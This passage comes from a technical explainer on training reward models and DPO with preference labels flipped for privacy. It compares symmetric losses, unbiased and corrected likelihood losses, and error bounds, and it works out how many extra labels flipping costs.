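Both corrections require q. A *symmetric loss* doesn't, because its values for a label and its reverse add up to a constant K:

ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) = K.

Averaging over the random flip gives

(1 − q)ℓ(h) + q·ℓ(−h) = (1 − 2q)ℓ(h) + qK.

So flips multiply the average loss by 1 − 2q and add qK, whatever the model's parameters. For any q below one half, the parameters that minimize the loss on clean labels therefore also minimize it on flipped labels. Putting a symmetric loss into the unbiased formula would only change its scale.

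*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, by Nishimori and colleagues, applies this idea to reward models and to DPO. They call the DPO version Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). They use three symmetric losses. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^h), falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at h = −1 to 0 at h = 1 and is flat outside that range. The unhinged loss is 1 − h.

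*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a symmetric loss that never goes below zero can't be convex. Symmetry makes ℓ(h) equal to K − ℓ(−h), which is concave if ℓ is convex, so ℓ would have to be a straight line. Any sloping straight line eventually goes below zero, as the unhinged loss does. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) offers a compromise for classifiers, the barrier hinge loss, which is convex and non-negative but symmetric only over part of its range.

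### What symmetric losses give up

A symmetric loss can't recover the size of the gaps, even from clean labels. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the average loss for the pair is (2p − 1)ℓ(h) + (1 − p)K. Whenever p is above one half, the best gap h is the one that minimizes ℓ(h), and p affects only how much a worse h raises the average loss. The sigmoid loss therefore drives the gap towards infinity for both a 51% and a 99% preference, while any gap of at least 1 minimizes the ramp loss.

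Discarding the sizes can also discard part of the ranking. In the four-response example with three comparisons, training on clean labels with the log loss places A above C because A's lead over D is larger than C's. A symmetric loss recovers only that both beat D, so it can't order A against B or C.

When a symmetric loss determines a ranking, that ranking may differ from the one that ordinary training would learn from clean labels. In the example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a majority prefers option a to each of the others, but b has the highest Borda score. The log loss used in ordinary training ranks b first, while the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, ranks a first. Switching to a symmetric loss therefore changes how the reward model combines people's conflicting preferences, as well as how it handles flipped labels.

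### Is the right order enough?

Nishimori and colleagues argue that order is sufficient for training a language model. They call a learned reward *rank-preserving* if, whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. They prove that the language model that maximizes such a reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, has a higher average true reward than the reference model. They assume that the reference model gives every response some probability and that the true rewards are not all equal.

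The proof uses the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability. This factor rises with the learned reward, and so with the true reward. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance between the factor and the true reward under the reference model. This covariance is positive because the two rise together.

However, a language model can earn more true reward than the reference model and still do worse on the objective that training is meant to optimize, which includes a penalty for drift. Suppose a language model gives two responses equally often before training, and the first has a true reward only 0.1 higher. With β = 1 and the correct gap, training would raise the first response's share to 52.5%. With a very large learned gap, the language model gives the first response almost every time. The average true reward rises by 0.05, consistent with the theorem, but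 the drift penalty is 0.69, so the result is much worse than no training. Raising β can limit the drift, but with the sigmoid loss the developer can't tell which gaps should be large.

### A theorem that holds for some losses and not others

A second theorem in the paper is meant to show that every *classification-calibrated* loss produces a rank-preserving reward. A loss is classification-calibrated if the score that minimizes it for any single case falls on the majority's side, as is true of the ordinary log loss. The theorem assumes that most people prefer the response with the higher true reward, and that every pair has some chance of being compared. Flipping labels at random violates neither assumption, because the majority stays on the same side.

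A modified version of the four-response example contradicts the theorem as stated, which implies that uncorrected training on flipped labels cannot reverse two responses. The original example fails the second condition because it uses only three or four of the six possible pairs. In the modified version, annotators compare all six, but they compare A with D, B with C, and C with D twenty times as often as each of the other three pairs. At q = 0.1, a majority of the flipped labels for each pair favours the better response. The log loss still gives A a reward of 2.42 and B a reward of 3.33, although A's true reward is higher.

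The error is in a step that uses a result about classifiers, which applies when the score for each pair can take any value. A reward model's score for a pair has to be the difference between two rewards, and on flipped labels no set of rewards can give every pair its best score. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) had already found the same problem in a related ranking task, scoring positive examples above negative ones. It proves that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for consistency when scores enter as differences, and gives the hinge loss as a counterexample.

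The conclusion still holds for the sigmoid and ramp losses. If majority preferences agree with one ranking, a reward model can output the true rewards multiplied by a large number, which makes every gap large and in the right direction. Each pair's loss then reaches its lowest possible value or comes arbitrarily close to it, so the borrowed result applies. If annotators in the example also compare A with B, and every pair is compared equally often, training on flipped labels with the sigmoid loss ranks A first, while training with the log loss ranks B first. The argument does not cover the unhinged loss, which has no lower bound.

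But if the rewards must stay within a range of less than about 8.5, the sigmoid loss leaves A and B tied at the top in that example, because the labels favour A over B by only 52% to 48% and the other comparisons outweigh that small margin. Any penalty or early stopping that keeps rewards small can therefore prevent a symmetric loss from ordering close pairs.

### Handwritten digits and language models

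Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each image's reward was its digit. They drew preference labels for 10,000 training pairs from the Bradley–Terry model, then flipped some of the labels. They trained a small network for 100 passes through the data. The table gives its accuracy on 1,000 test pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Flip rate q | Ordinary log loss | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
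|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 77.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 76.9% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| 0.3 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.4 | 58.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 61.6% |

The ramp loss beat the log loss by 16 points at q = 0.3, but probably not because of the identity behind symmetric losses. The digits were paired at random, so all pairs of different digits were about equally common, and in that case uncorrected training with unlimited labels gets the order right. The log loss most likely did badly because 100 passes gave the network time to memorize false labels, which a loss with a fading push discourages. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but its push never fades, and it did no better than the log loss at q = 0.2. By this reasoning, the corrected likelihood should do well on the same test, but the paper doesn't include it.

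For language models, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. One comparison method was the loss from Liang and colleagues, a weighted sum of the log loss and the sigmoid loss. At the setting used here, the sigmoid loss has 14 times the weight of the log loss, so the push from an implausible label falls to about a quarter of its ordinary strength rather than to zero.

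| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, q = 0.4 | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Unbiased loss | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Log and sigmoid mixed | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

On UltraFeedback at q = 0.4, the sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 5.2 points. It was 3.0 points ahead with no flips, so only about two points of the lead can come from greater robustness to flips. On HH-RLHF, robustness can account for about one point. The standard deviations are between 1 and 2 points, but they cover ten rounds of generating responses, not ten training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

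The row for the unbiased loss needs some caution because the formula in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign on its second term. It adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which makes it a rescaled form of label smoothing. The printed formula for label smoothing also has an error. Its two weights are swapped, so with no flips it would train the model to prefer the rejected response. This must be a misprint, because the model trained with label smoothing scored 84.3% on HH-RLHF without flips. The results don't show whether the code for the unbiased loss has the same error as its formula.

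### The four losses compared

The table assumes a flip rate below one half, and its answers about gaps also assume unlimited labels. Convexity and bounds refer to the loss as a function of the reward gap.

| Loss | Is q needed? | Are gaps recovered? | Convex? | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss (log loss) | Yes | Yes; matches clean training even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong | Yes | No, in either direction |
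| Corrected likelihood | Yes | Yes, if clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model | No | Yes, between −log(1 − q) and −log q |
| Symmetric losses | No | No, only the order | Sigmoid and ramp no, unhinged yes | Sigmoid and ramp yes, unhinged no |
| Label smoothing | Yes, as the smoothing rate | No, it shrinks them further | Yes | Only from below |

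## How many more labels flipping costs

With unlimited labels, the unbiased loss and the corrected likelihood both recover the true reward gaps. With a limited number, a developer who flips labels at rate q needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels as one who doesn't to reach the same accuracy. At ε = 1, this is about 4.7 times as many.

### Where the factor comes from

If people are evenly split between two responses, the share of n labels that favours the first response varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. Flipping labels doesn't change this, because a reversed fair coin toss is still a fair coin toss. But flipping shrinks the differences the developer wants to detect. If 60% of people preferred the first response, the expected share would be 10 points above 50% with clean labels, but only 5 points above it with labels flipped with probability q = 0.25. To detect the smaller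 difference equally well, the developer needs half the standard error, which takes four times as many labels. In general, flipping multiplies the signal by 1 − 2q and leaves the noise the same, so the number of labels has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)².

The unbiased loss corrects for the flipped labels on average, but it makes the training steps vary more from label to label. At q = 0.25, its targets for the predicted probability are 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0. In general, the targets are 1/(1 − 2q) times as far apart, so the steps vary 1/(1 − 2q) times as much, and averaging out that variation takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels.

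| Flip rate q | Privacy budget ε | Signal left, 1 − 2q | Flipped labels needed per clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | 3 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.269 | 1 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| 0.378 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 16.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 401 |

When ε is small, 1 − 2q is close to ε/2, so the factor is close to 4/ε² and halving ε roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The figures are exact for pairs on which people are evenly split, and the factor is larger for pairs on which most people prefer the same response.

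*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) calls (1 − 2q)²n the effective sample size of n labels flipped with probability q. By this measure, the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF would be worth about 34,000 clean labels at ε = 1 and 9,600 at ε = 0.5.

### Upper and lower bounds on the error

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove how quickly the error of the unbiased loss falls when the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features. The features could be the outputs of a pretrained language model's last hidden layer, in which case training adjusts only the d weights on top. Let θ* be the true weights, with norm at most B, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimize the unbiased loss on n flipped labels. Every feature vector has norm at most L. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

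‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ (C/γ) · 1/(1 − 2q) · √((d + log(1/α))/n) + C′B√λ.

C and C′ are fixed constants, and γ depends on the largest possible reward gap. The developer can choose a positive λ small enough that the last term is no larger than the first in order of magnitude. Apart from a small adjustment for λ, the left side is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward gaps over the compared pairs, so the theorem bounds the error in the gap sizes themselves. Flipping multiplies the main term by 1/(1 − 2q). Since this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, bringing it back down takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels.

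An upper bound alone leaves open the possibility that a better method would need fewer labels. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan therefore also prove a lower bound for every method that satisfies ε-label privacy in the local model. For large enough n and some true weights, the mean squared error is at least a constant times

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n).

The first term applies even to clean labels, and the second comes from the privacy requirement. Their sum matches the square of the upper bound in its dependence on ε, up to a constant factor, because 1/(1 − 2q)² is never more than five times 1 + 1/(e^ε − 1)².

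The proof starts from a large set of candidate weight vectors, spaced far enough apart that a sufficiently accurate estimate would identify the true one. Randomizing a label limits how much information it carries about the true candidate, and at small ε this limit is proportional to (e^ε − 1)². With too few labels, no procedure can identify the true candidate, so none can estimate the weights accurately. This holds for any method of processing the randomized labels, including any new loss function.

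If annotators pick the best of K responses, the factor 1/(1 − 2q) in the upper bound becomes (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1.1, this factor is 2 for two responses and 3 for four. Under this bound, picking from four responses therefore takes nine times as many private labels as clean ones, compared with four times as many for pairs.

### What the constant hides

The constant in the upper bound is

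γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB)).

The largest reward gap the assumptions allow is 2LB, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at that gap. When the gap is large, a change in reward barely changes the preference probability, so labels give little information about the gap's size. The bound grows with 1/γ, which is about 5 for a largest gap of 1, 22 for a gap of 3 and 405 for a gap of 6.

The number of labels needed to guarantee a given error grows with the square of 1/γ. Raising the largest allowed gap from 3 to 6 therefore multiplies the number of labels by about 335, while flipping labels at ε = 1 multiplies it by 4.7. The paper states a mismatch of about e^(LB) between its upper and lower bounds, but the formula for γ gives about e^(2LB).

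The constant is pessimistic because the proof treats every pair as if it had the largest possible gap. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan list a milder dependence as an open problem. The same constant appears in the bound for clean labels, so it cancels when a developer compares the two bounds. But it makes the theorem useless for deciding how many labels to collect.

Their simulations drew the true weights and the features at random, with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, privacy budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and 100 repetitions. With five features, the error fell as the number of labels grew. It was lowest for clean labels, higher for a method with a trusted party and highest for randomized response, as the theory predicts.

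This confirms the order of the methods but is a weak test of the factor itself. At ε = 0.1, 10,000 flipped labels are only about as useful as 25 clean ones. The simulated training steps also left out the division by 1 − 2q, which made them about a twentieth of the usual size on average at ε = 0.1. All methods used the same untuned learning rate, so slow training may explain some of the extra error.

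### From reward errors to a worse language model

For DPO, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan bound the *suboptimality gap*, which is the average true reward of the ideal language model minus that of the trained one. The ideal model is the one that best balances true reward against drift from the reference model. They assume that the logarithm of each response's probability is a weighted sum of d features, up to a normalizing constant. The gap after training with the unbiased loss is then at most of order

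√κ / (γβ(1 − 2q)) · √(d/n).

Here β is the strength of the drift penalty, and γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range. The coverage constant κ compares how much the features can vary in any candidate language model's responses with how much they vary in the reference model's responses in the direction where they vary least.

The bound requires the reference model's responses to vary in every direction of feature space. If they don't, κ is infinite. For example, if the reference model always answers politely, the labels contain no information about how much people value politeness. A trained model that became less polite could then lose any amount of reward. The pairs in the training sample must also cover every direction. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term that falls only with the fourth root of n.

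To guarantee a gap of at most Δ, the developer needs about κd/(Δ²γ²β²(1 − 2q)²) labels, which is 1/(1 − 2q)² times the number needed with clean labels (q = 0). This derivation doesn't extend to full neural networks, because their error bound includes a term that stays above zero however many labels the developer collects.

### Faster rates under the drift penalty

Halving the gap in that bound takes four times as many labels. Wu, Thareja and colleagues show that twice as many are enough if the gap also counts the drift penalty, as the training objective does. Their bound is proportional to

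D² · e^R · log N / (β(1 − 2q)²n),

where R is the largest possible reward and D² measures how well the reference model's responses cover those of the ideal model. N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate closely. For a weighted sum of d features, log N is roughly proportional to d.

The faster rate is possible because the ideal language model maximizes the penalized objective, which is flat at its maximum. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their true reward gap is 1, and β = 1. The ideal model then gives the better response 73.1% of the time. The table shows what happens when the learned gap is too small.

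| Learned gap | Better response given | Loss in average reward | Loss in penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 71.1% | 0.020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.8 | 69.0% | 0.041 | 0.0042 |

Doubling the error in the learned gaps doubles the loss in average reward but quadruples the loss in the penalized objective. The error falls as 1/√n, so the loss in average reward also falls as 1/√n, while the loss in the penalized objective falls as 1/n.

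Flipping requires 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels to reach the same bound, whether the bound is on lost average reward or on the penalized loss. But if the number of labels is fixed, flipping at ε = 1 multiplies the bound on lost average reward by 2.2 and the bound on the penalized loss by 4.7.

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on n and ε, for budgets up to 1. The bound first falls as 1/((e^ε − 1)√n), then faster, as 1/((e^ε − 1)²n), once n passes a threshold proportional to 1/(β²(e^ε − 1)²). Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 therefore means the developer needs about 270 times as many labels to reach the faster rate. A weak drift penalty also raises the threshold, because the penalized objective is then almost the same as average reward.

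The same paper includes a small experiment with 38,821 preference pairs and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At ε = 0.1, the pairs are worth about 97 clean labels, and the trained model's win rate was 53.0%, down from 53.8% before preference training. At ε = 2, the pairs are worth about 22,500 clean labels, and the win rate was 60.7%.

### The corrected likelihood costs no more

Wu and colleagues estimate the reward with the corrected likelihood. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan had obtained a bound for this method only when the privacy budget ε exceeds a threshold set by the largest gap. In December 2025, Weng and colleagues showed that the corrected likelihood reaches the near-optimal rate at every ε.

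The proof avoids the curvature problem by starting with probabilities instead of rewards. Maximizing the corrected likelihood is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation on the flipped labels, so a standard result bounds the squared error in the predicted probabilities for those labels. With n labels and M candidate models, one of them correct, this error is about (log M)/n on average. An error in a clean preference probability is exactly 1/(1 − 2q) times the corresponding error for a flipped label, so dividing the bound by (1 − 2q)² bounds the squared error in the clean probabilities. Converting probabilities into reward gaps still introduces a constant that grows exponentially with the largest gap.

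Both corrections need the same number of labels up to constant factors, so the choice between them depends on convexity, memorization and whether the Bradley–Terry model holds. In a small test, Weng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic preferences about financial advice, with labels flipped at ε = 0.5. Three corrected losses (the unbiased log loss, the corrected likelihood and a squared loss) all had win rates of about 64% to 66%. The standard deviations over five runs were as large as 5.6 points, so the test could not have detected a modest difference.

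Weng and colleagues also weaken the coverage condition by adding a second drift penalty, which rises steeply when the trained model gives responses that are rare under the reference model. The reference model then only has to cover the responses a good language model would give, instead of every direction in feature space. The bound on lost average reward is still proportional to 1/(1 − 2q) and to 1/√n.

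Both groups prove similar results for labels collected while the language model is training. Choosing new responses to compare can remove the dependence on how well an existing dataset covers good answers, but flipping still increases the number of labels needed. Wu and colleagues warn that their algorithm for this setting often requires too much computation to run, and they tested only the version for existing datasets.

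### What a trusted party saves

Suppose the trusted party in the central model wants to publish the share of people who prefer the first response. Changing one of n labels moves the share by 1/n, so the party can protect every label by adding a single random number to it, with a standard deviation of √2/(εn). Randomized response adds noise to each of the n labels separately. The table shows how many labels each approach needs to match the precision of 1,000 clean ones when people are evenly split.

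| Privacy budget ε | Trusted party adds noise once | Randomized response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,008 | 4,683 |
| 0.5 | 1,031 | 16,671 |
| 0.1 | 1,525 | 400,667 |

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan do the same for a reward model. The trusted party trains on clean labels with the ordinary log loss, a penalty on large weights, and an extra term w·θ, where w is a random noise vector drawn once. Because this noise is added only once to the total loss, its effect on the learned weights shrinks as the number of labels grows. Ignoring constants and the dependence on d, the error is of order 1/√n from the limited sample plus 1/(εn) from privacy. In the local model with small ε, privacy instead adds an error of order 1/(ε√n), which falls no faster than the sampling error. More labels therefore make the privacy error negligible relative to the sampling error only in the central model. The central upper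 and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about d, even when the largest gap is small.

Cho and Sun find a similar advantage even when the trusted party protects whole records, including prompts and responses. They add noise while training the reward model and bound the loss in the penalized objective by terms of order d/n and d/(n²ε²). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the second term, which comes from privacy, is smaller than the first once n exceeds about 1/ε², or 100 records at ε = 0.1. In their simulations, results for different privacy budgets moved closer together as the dataset grew. The theory requires fixed features and good coverage by the reference model.

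### When flipping is worth its price

Given these figures, there is little reason to flip labels if annotators trust someone to hold the clean ones. Flipping is useful when nobody is allowed to hold the clean labels, and Wu and colleagues mention labelers who are unwilling, or legally unable, to share their raw choices.

The extra labels are easiest to justify for budgets between about 1 and 3. At ε = 3, flipping takes only 22% more labels but gives weak protection. Tightening the budget from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the confidence an observer can reach from 73% to 62%, but takes 3.6 times as many labels. A developer who already has several times more labels than the reward model needs can use flipping without collecting any more.

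Flipping can improve accuracy if it makes people more honest, which was Warner's original purpose. Suppose half of annotators prefer the first response, but one in ten of those hides this preference when asked directly. Direct labels then give an estimate of 45%, however many the developer collects. If everybody answers truthfully when protected by a random flip, labels flipped at ε = 1 give a smaller mean squared error once the developer has about 370 of them. With fewer labels, the noise from the flips adds more error than the dishonesty would. This threshold depends on how many people would otherwise misreport, which a developer would need to test.

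### Annotators who give many labels

The figures so far assume that the privacy budget covers one label. If it has to cover everything an annotator contributes, randomized response needs many more labels. With ε = 1 split over ten labels, the flip rate is 0.475, and it takes about 400 flipped labels to match one clean one.

Ten labels at this flip rate are together worth 0.025 clean labels, while one label that uses the whole budget is worth 0.21. A developer would learn more than eight times as much from each person by asking for one label instead of ten. Matching 10,000 clean labels would take about 47,000 people who each give one label, or 400,000 who each give ten.

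Zhang and colleagues prove the same pattern for reward models. With n people giving m labels each, their bound on the error from randomized response grows as √(m/n)/ε when m is large, so extra labels from the same people make the guarantee worse. They also prove a lower bound for methods that protect whole users, which falls as 1/√m, so it does not rule out a method that gains from extra labels.

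The proposed algorithm, AUP-RLHF, requires a trusted party and doesn't flip labels. At each training step, it samples a group of users and, for each user, averages the changes to the reward model computed from that user's clean labels. A privacy-protected test checks whether most of these averages are close together, and training stops if the test fails. Otherwise, the algorithm tends to drop users whose averages are far from the rest. It then averages the remaining users' results, adds random noise and updates the reward model.

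The noise can be small because an average over many labels varies less than a single label. The permitted distance between users shrinks as 1/√m, and the noise shrinks with it. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the error is of order d√d/(√m·nε). This is smaller than their bound for randomized response once m√n exceeds √d, but still larger than their lower bound by a factor of about d.

The analysis assumes that all annotators' labels reflect the same true reward. If annotators have different tastes, their averages will differ no matter how many labels each gives. The noise then cannot shrink as the theory predicts, and removing outliers may exclude people with unusual preferences.

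Zhang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 labels each. With randomized response, these 90,000 labels would be worth about 80 clean ones at a total budget of ε = 3 and about 570 at ε = 8. AUP-RLHF did better than randomized response and two other private methods. But at ε = 3, every private method produced language models that won less than half of their comparisons with the model they had started from. Raising ε from 3 to 8 increased AUP-RLHF's win rate with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 39% to 63%, but ε = 8 would let an observer go from 50% to 99.97% certainty about a user's labels.

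They also found that AUP-RLHF adds more noise when the same total number of labels comes from fewer people. At ε = 3, going from 5 to 50 labels per person more than tripled the noise, from 0.139 to 0.461. AUP-RLHF usually added less noise than a simpler method that limits each user's influence to a fixed size, but with 50 labels per person at ε = 1 it added slightly more (2.43 against 2.40). Even with a trusted party, a developer who can afford a fixed number of labels can reduce the noise by collecting them from more people.

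## Close, lopsided and rare comparisons

The factor 1/(1 − 2q)² is exact only for pairs that split people evenly. For other pairs, the number of extra labels needed depends on whether a developer wants to know which response is better or how much better it is. Close pairs need the most labels to order correctly. Flipping removes the most information about the size of the gap from lopsided pairs. Rare kinds of comparison may have too few labels to determine either the order or the size of the gap.

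### Which response is better

For a single pair, the simplest way to find the better response is to go with the majority of labels. If p is the clean preference and p' the preference after flipping, the majority is right with probability 95% once the number of labels reaches about

2.7 × p'(1 − p') / (p' − ½)².

| Clean preference | Clean labels needed | Labels needed at q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 6,800 | 27,100 |
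| 55% | 270 | 1,080 |
| 60% | 65 | 270 |
| 75% | 9 | 41 |
| 95% | 1 | 11 |

The 95% pair has the largest multiplier in the table, but 11 labels are still very few.

Correcting for the flips doesn't change these numbers. Warner's formula gives an estimate above 50% exactly when the raw share is above 50%, so the correction never changes which response has the majority. It can improve the order only of responses that the model compares indirectly, through other responses or shared features.

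The majority label is often wrong on very close pairs, but each mistake loses little reward. Suppose each pair has 100 labels, each flipped with probability q = 0.25. The expected loss from trusting the majority is the reward gap times the chance that the majority is wrong. This loss peaks at about 0.07 for a gap of 0.3 (a 57% preference) and falls for closer pairs, because the smaller gap outweighs the higher chance of a mistake. With 100 clean labels, the peak is half as high and occurs at half the gap.

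Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for rankings of many items. Their bound on the ranking error falls exponentially with the product of the number of labels, the average of (1 − 2q)² and the squared gap between neighbouring items. Only the gap between items K and K + 1 matters for finding the top K items. A full ranking depends on every gap between neighbours, so a few near-ties can make its error fall more slowly.

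In one of their simulations, 300 users each compared about half of all pairs among 30 items, with privacy budgets between 1 and 5. Neighbouring items differed in score by 0.15, so a user would prefer the better one 54% of the time. The method found the top 15 items without error, even though the roughly 150 labels for two neighbours would by themselves favour the wrong item about one time in five. Comparisons with the other 28 items supplied the missing information.

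They also tested the method on real choices by 60 people among 10 cars. It lowered the average ranking error from 0.084 with uncorrected training to 0.076. Everyone had compared every pair, and in that case uncorrected training already gives the right order if there are enough labels. The gain therefore probably came from another part of the method, which gives more weight to people with lower flip rates.

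### How much better it is

The size of a gap is harder to learn than its direction. Fisher information is the standard measure of how much information a label carries about a quantity. In a large sample, the smallest possible standard error of an estimate of that quantity is one divided by the square root of the total Fisher information.

If a label favours the first response with probability P, its information about the reward gap z is the squared slope of P with respect to z, divided by P(1 − P). For a clean label, the slope is p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). Flipping multiplies the slope by 1 − 2q and changes the denominator to p'(1 − p'). The share of information that survives is therefore

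(1 − 2q)² × p(1 − p) / [p'(1 − p')].

| Clean preference | True gap | Information left at q = 0.25 | Flipped labels per clean label, q = 0.1 | Flipped labels per clean label, q = 0.25 | Labels for a standard error of 0.1, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 1.6 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 20% | 1.8 | 5 | 2,700 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 11% | 2.6 | 9 | 10,400 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 6% | 4.0 | 17 | 35,300 |
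| 99% | 4.60 | 1.3% | 15 | 77 | 775,000 |

On a lopsided pair, almost all the information about the gap comes from how often contrary labels appear. If the clean preference falls from 99% to 98%, the share of contrary labels before flipping doubles from 1% to 2%. After flipping with probability q = 0.25, the share rises only from 25.5% to 26%, a change that noise can easily hide.

The upper bounds on reward error don't reflect this difference because they treat clean labels as equally noisy on every pair. Clean labels are much less noisy on a lopsided pair than on an even one, and flipping removes most of that advantage. A single clean label has a variance of 0.25 on an evenly split pair and 0.05 on a 95% pair. At q = 0.25, the variance formula from Xu and colleagues gives 1.00 and 0.80 for a single label corrected with Warner's formula.

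With n clean answers, the mean squared error of an estimated proportion p is p(1 − p)/n, which is small when p is near 0 or 1. Local privacy, which requires randomizing each person's data before anyone collects it, removes this advantage however the data is randomized. *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi and Ruan, 2018) proves that the error under local privacy is at least a constant times 1/(nε²), whatever p is, and that randomized response achieves this bound up to a constant when ε is not too large. The lower bound also holds under several weaker definitions of privacy.

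They find the same result in a logistic model with a single parameter θ, which is a Bradley–Terry model with one feature. On clean data, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks in proportion to e^(−|θ|/2) as |θ| grows, so problems with strong preferences are easy. Their lower bound for private data does not improve in this way until the error is already about as small as the rarer outcome's probability.

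The difference between a 95% and a 99% preference rarely matters when choosing between two responses. But training a language model on the rewards with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by 19 for a 95% preference and by 99 for a 99% preference.

### When correcting makes the error larger

Correcting removes the bias in the estimated gap but adds variance, so with few labels the corrected gap can be further from the truth on average. For one pair at q = 0.25 with a true gap of 1, the corrected gap is closer on average only above about 70 labels, by large-sample formulas. If the true gap is 0.2, that threshold rises to about 1,200 labels because there is much less bias to remove.

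Medical statisticians have seen the same trade-off. *Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome* (Luan, Pan and colleagues, 2005) uses a telephone survey of farm injuries. A check against medical records suggested that such interviews missed 31% of real injuries and recorded an injury for 1.7% of uninjured people. The researchers simulated data with similar errors and fitted a logistic regression, either ignoring the errors or correcting the likelihood for them.

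With 1,000 records, the correction usually made the estimates worse. For a person whose true risk of injury was 14.8%, the mean squared error of the estimated risk was 0.0038 without the correction and 0.0151 with it. With 3,687 records, the two methods were closer, though the corrected estimate of the effect of gender still had the larger error. At that sample size, ignoring the misclassification meant that nominal 95% confidence intervals for the effect of working hours contained the true value only 73% of the time. The trade-off between correcting misclassification and ignoring it also applies to randomized response, but these numbers don't, because the error rates in this study differed between injured and uninjured people and varied with working hours.

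### The two corrections use lopsided pairs differently

The unbiased loss and the corrected likelihood give the same estimate for an isolated pair. They differ when one parameter has to fit several kinds of pair, and the difference can be large.

Suppose the reward is θ times one feature of the text, and the true θ is 1. A dataset has 10,000 comparisons in which the feature differs by 1, giving a 73% preference, and 10,000 in which it differs by 4, giving a 98% preference. The table shows the large-sample standard error of θ, with q = 0.25 for the flipped labels.

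| Labels and loss | Only the 73% pairs | Only the 98% pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary log loss | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Flipped labels, unbiased loss | 0.049 | 0.124 | 0.076 |
| Flipped labels, corrected likelihood | 0.049 | 0.124 | 0.046 |

With the unbiased loss, adding 10,000 lopsided comparisons makes the estimate worse. The developer would do better to throw them away.

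In effect, each method averages the estimates from the two groups. The unbiased loss uses the weights that are right for clean labels, 41% for the 73% pairs and 59% for the 98% pairs. But flipping makes the second group's estimate 2.5 times as uncertain as the first's. The corrected likelihood accounts for this with weights of 86% and 14%. To match the corrected likelihood's precision here, the unbiased loss would need about 2.7 times as many labels in each group, a constant factor of the kind that the theoretical error bounds leave out.

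The same difference shows up in single training steps. About 95% of contrary labels on the 98% pairs are false, compared with about 48% on the 73% pairs. A contrary label on a 98% pair still moves θ almost five times as far as one on a 73% pair under the unbiased loss, but only about half as far under the corrected likelihood.

For any label, the gradient of the corrected likelihood with respect to the gap equals that of the unbiased loss multiplied by the surviving share of information, (1 − 2q)²p(1 − p)/[p'(1 − p')], where p is the model's current prediction. A developer who prefers the unbiased loss can therefore get most of the corrected likelihood's benefit by training a preliminary model on separate labels, computing this share for each pair and using it as a fixed weight. The weighted loss is still convex in the gaps, and it is an unbiased estimate of the clean-label loss with the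 same weights. If people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, giving lopsided pairs less weight changes how the reward model trades off fitting some pairs against others.

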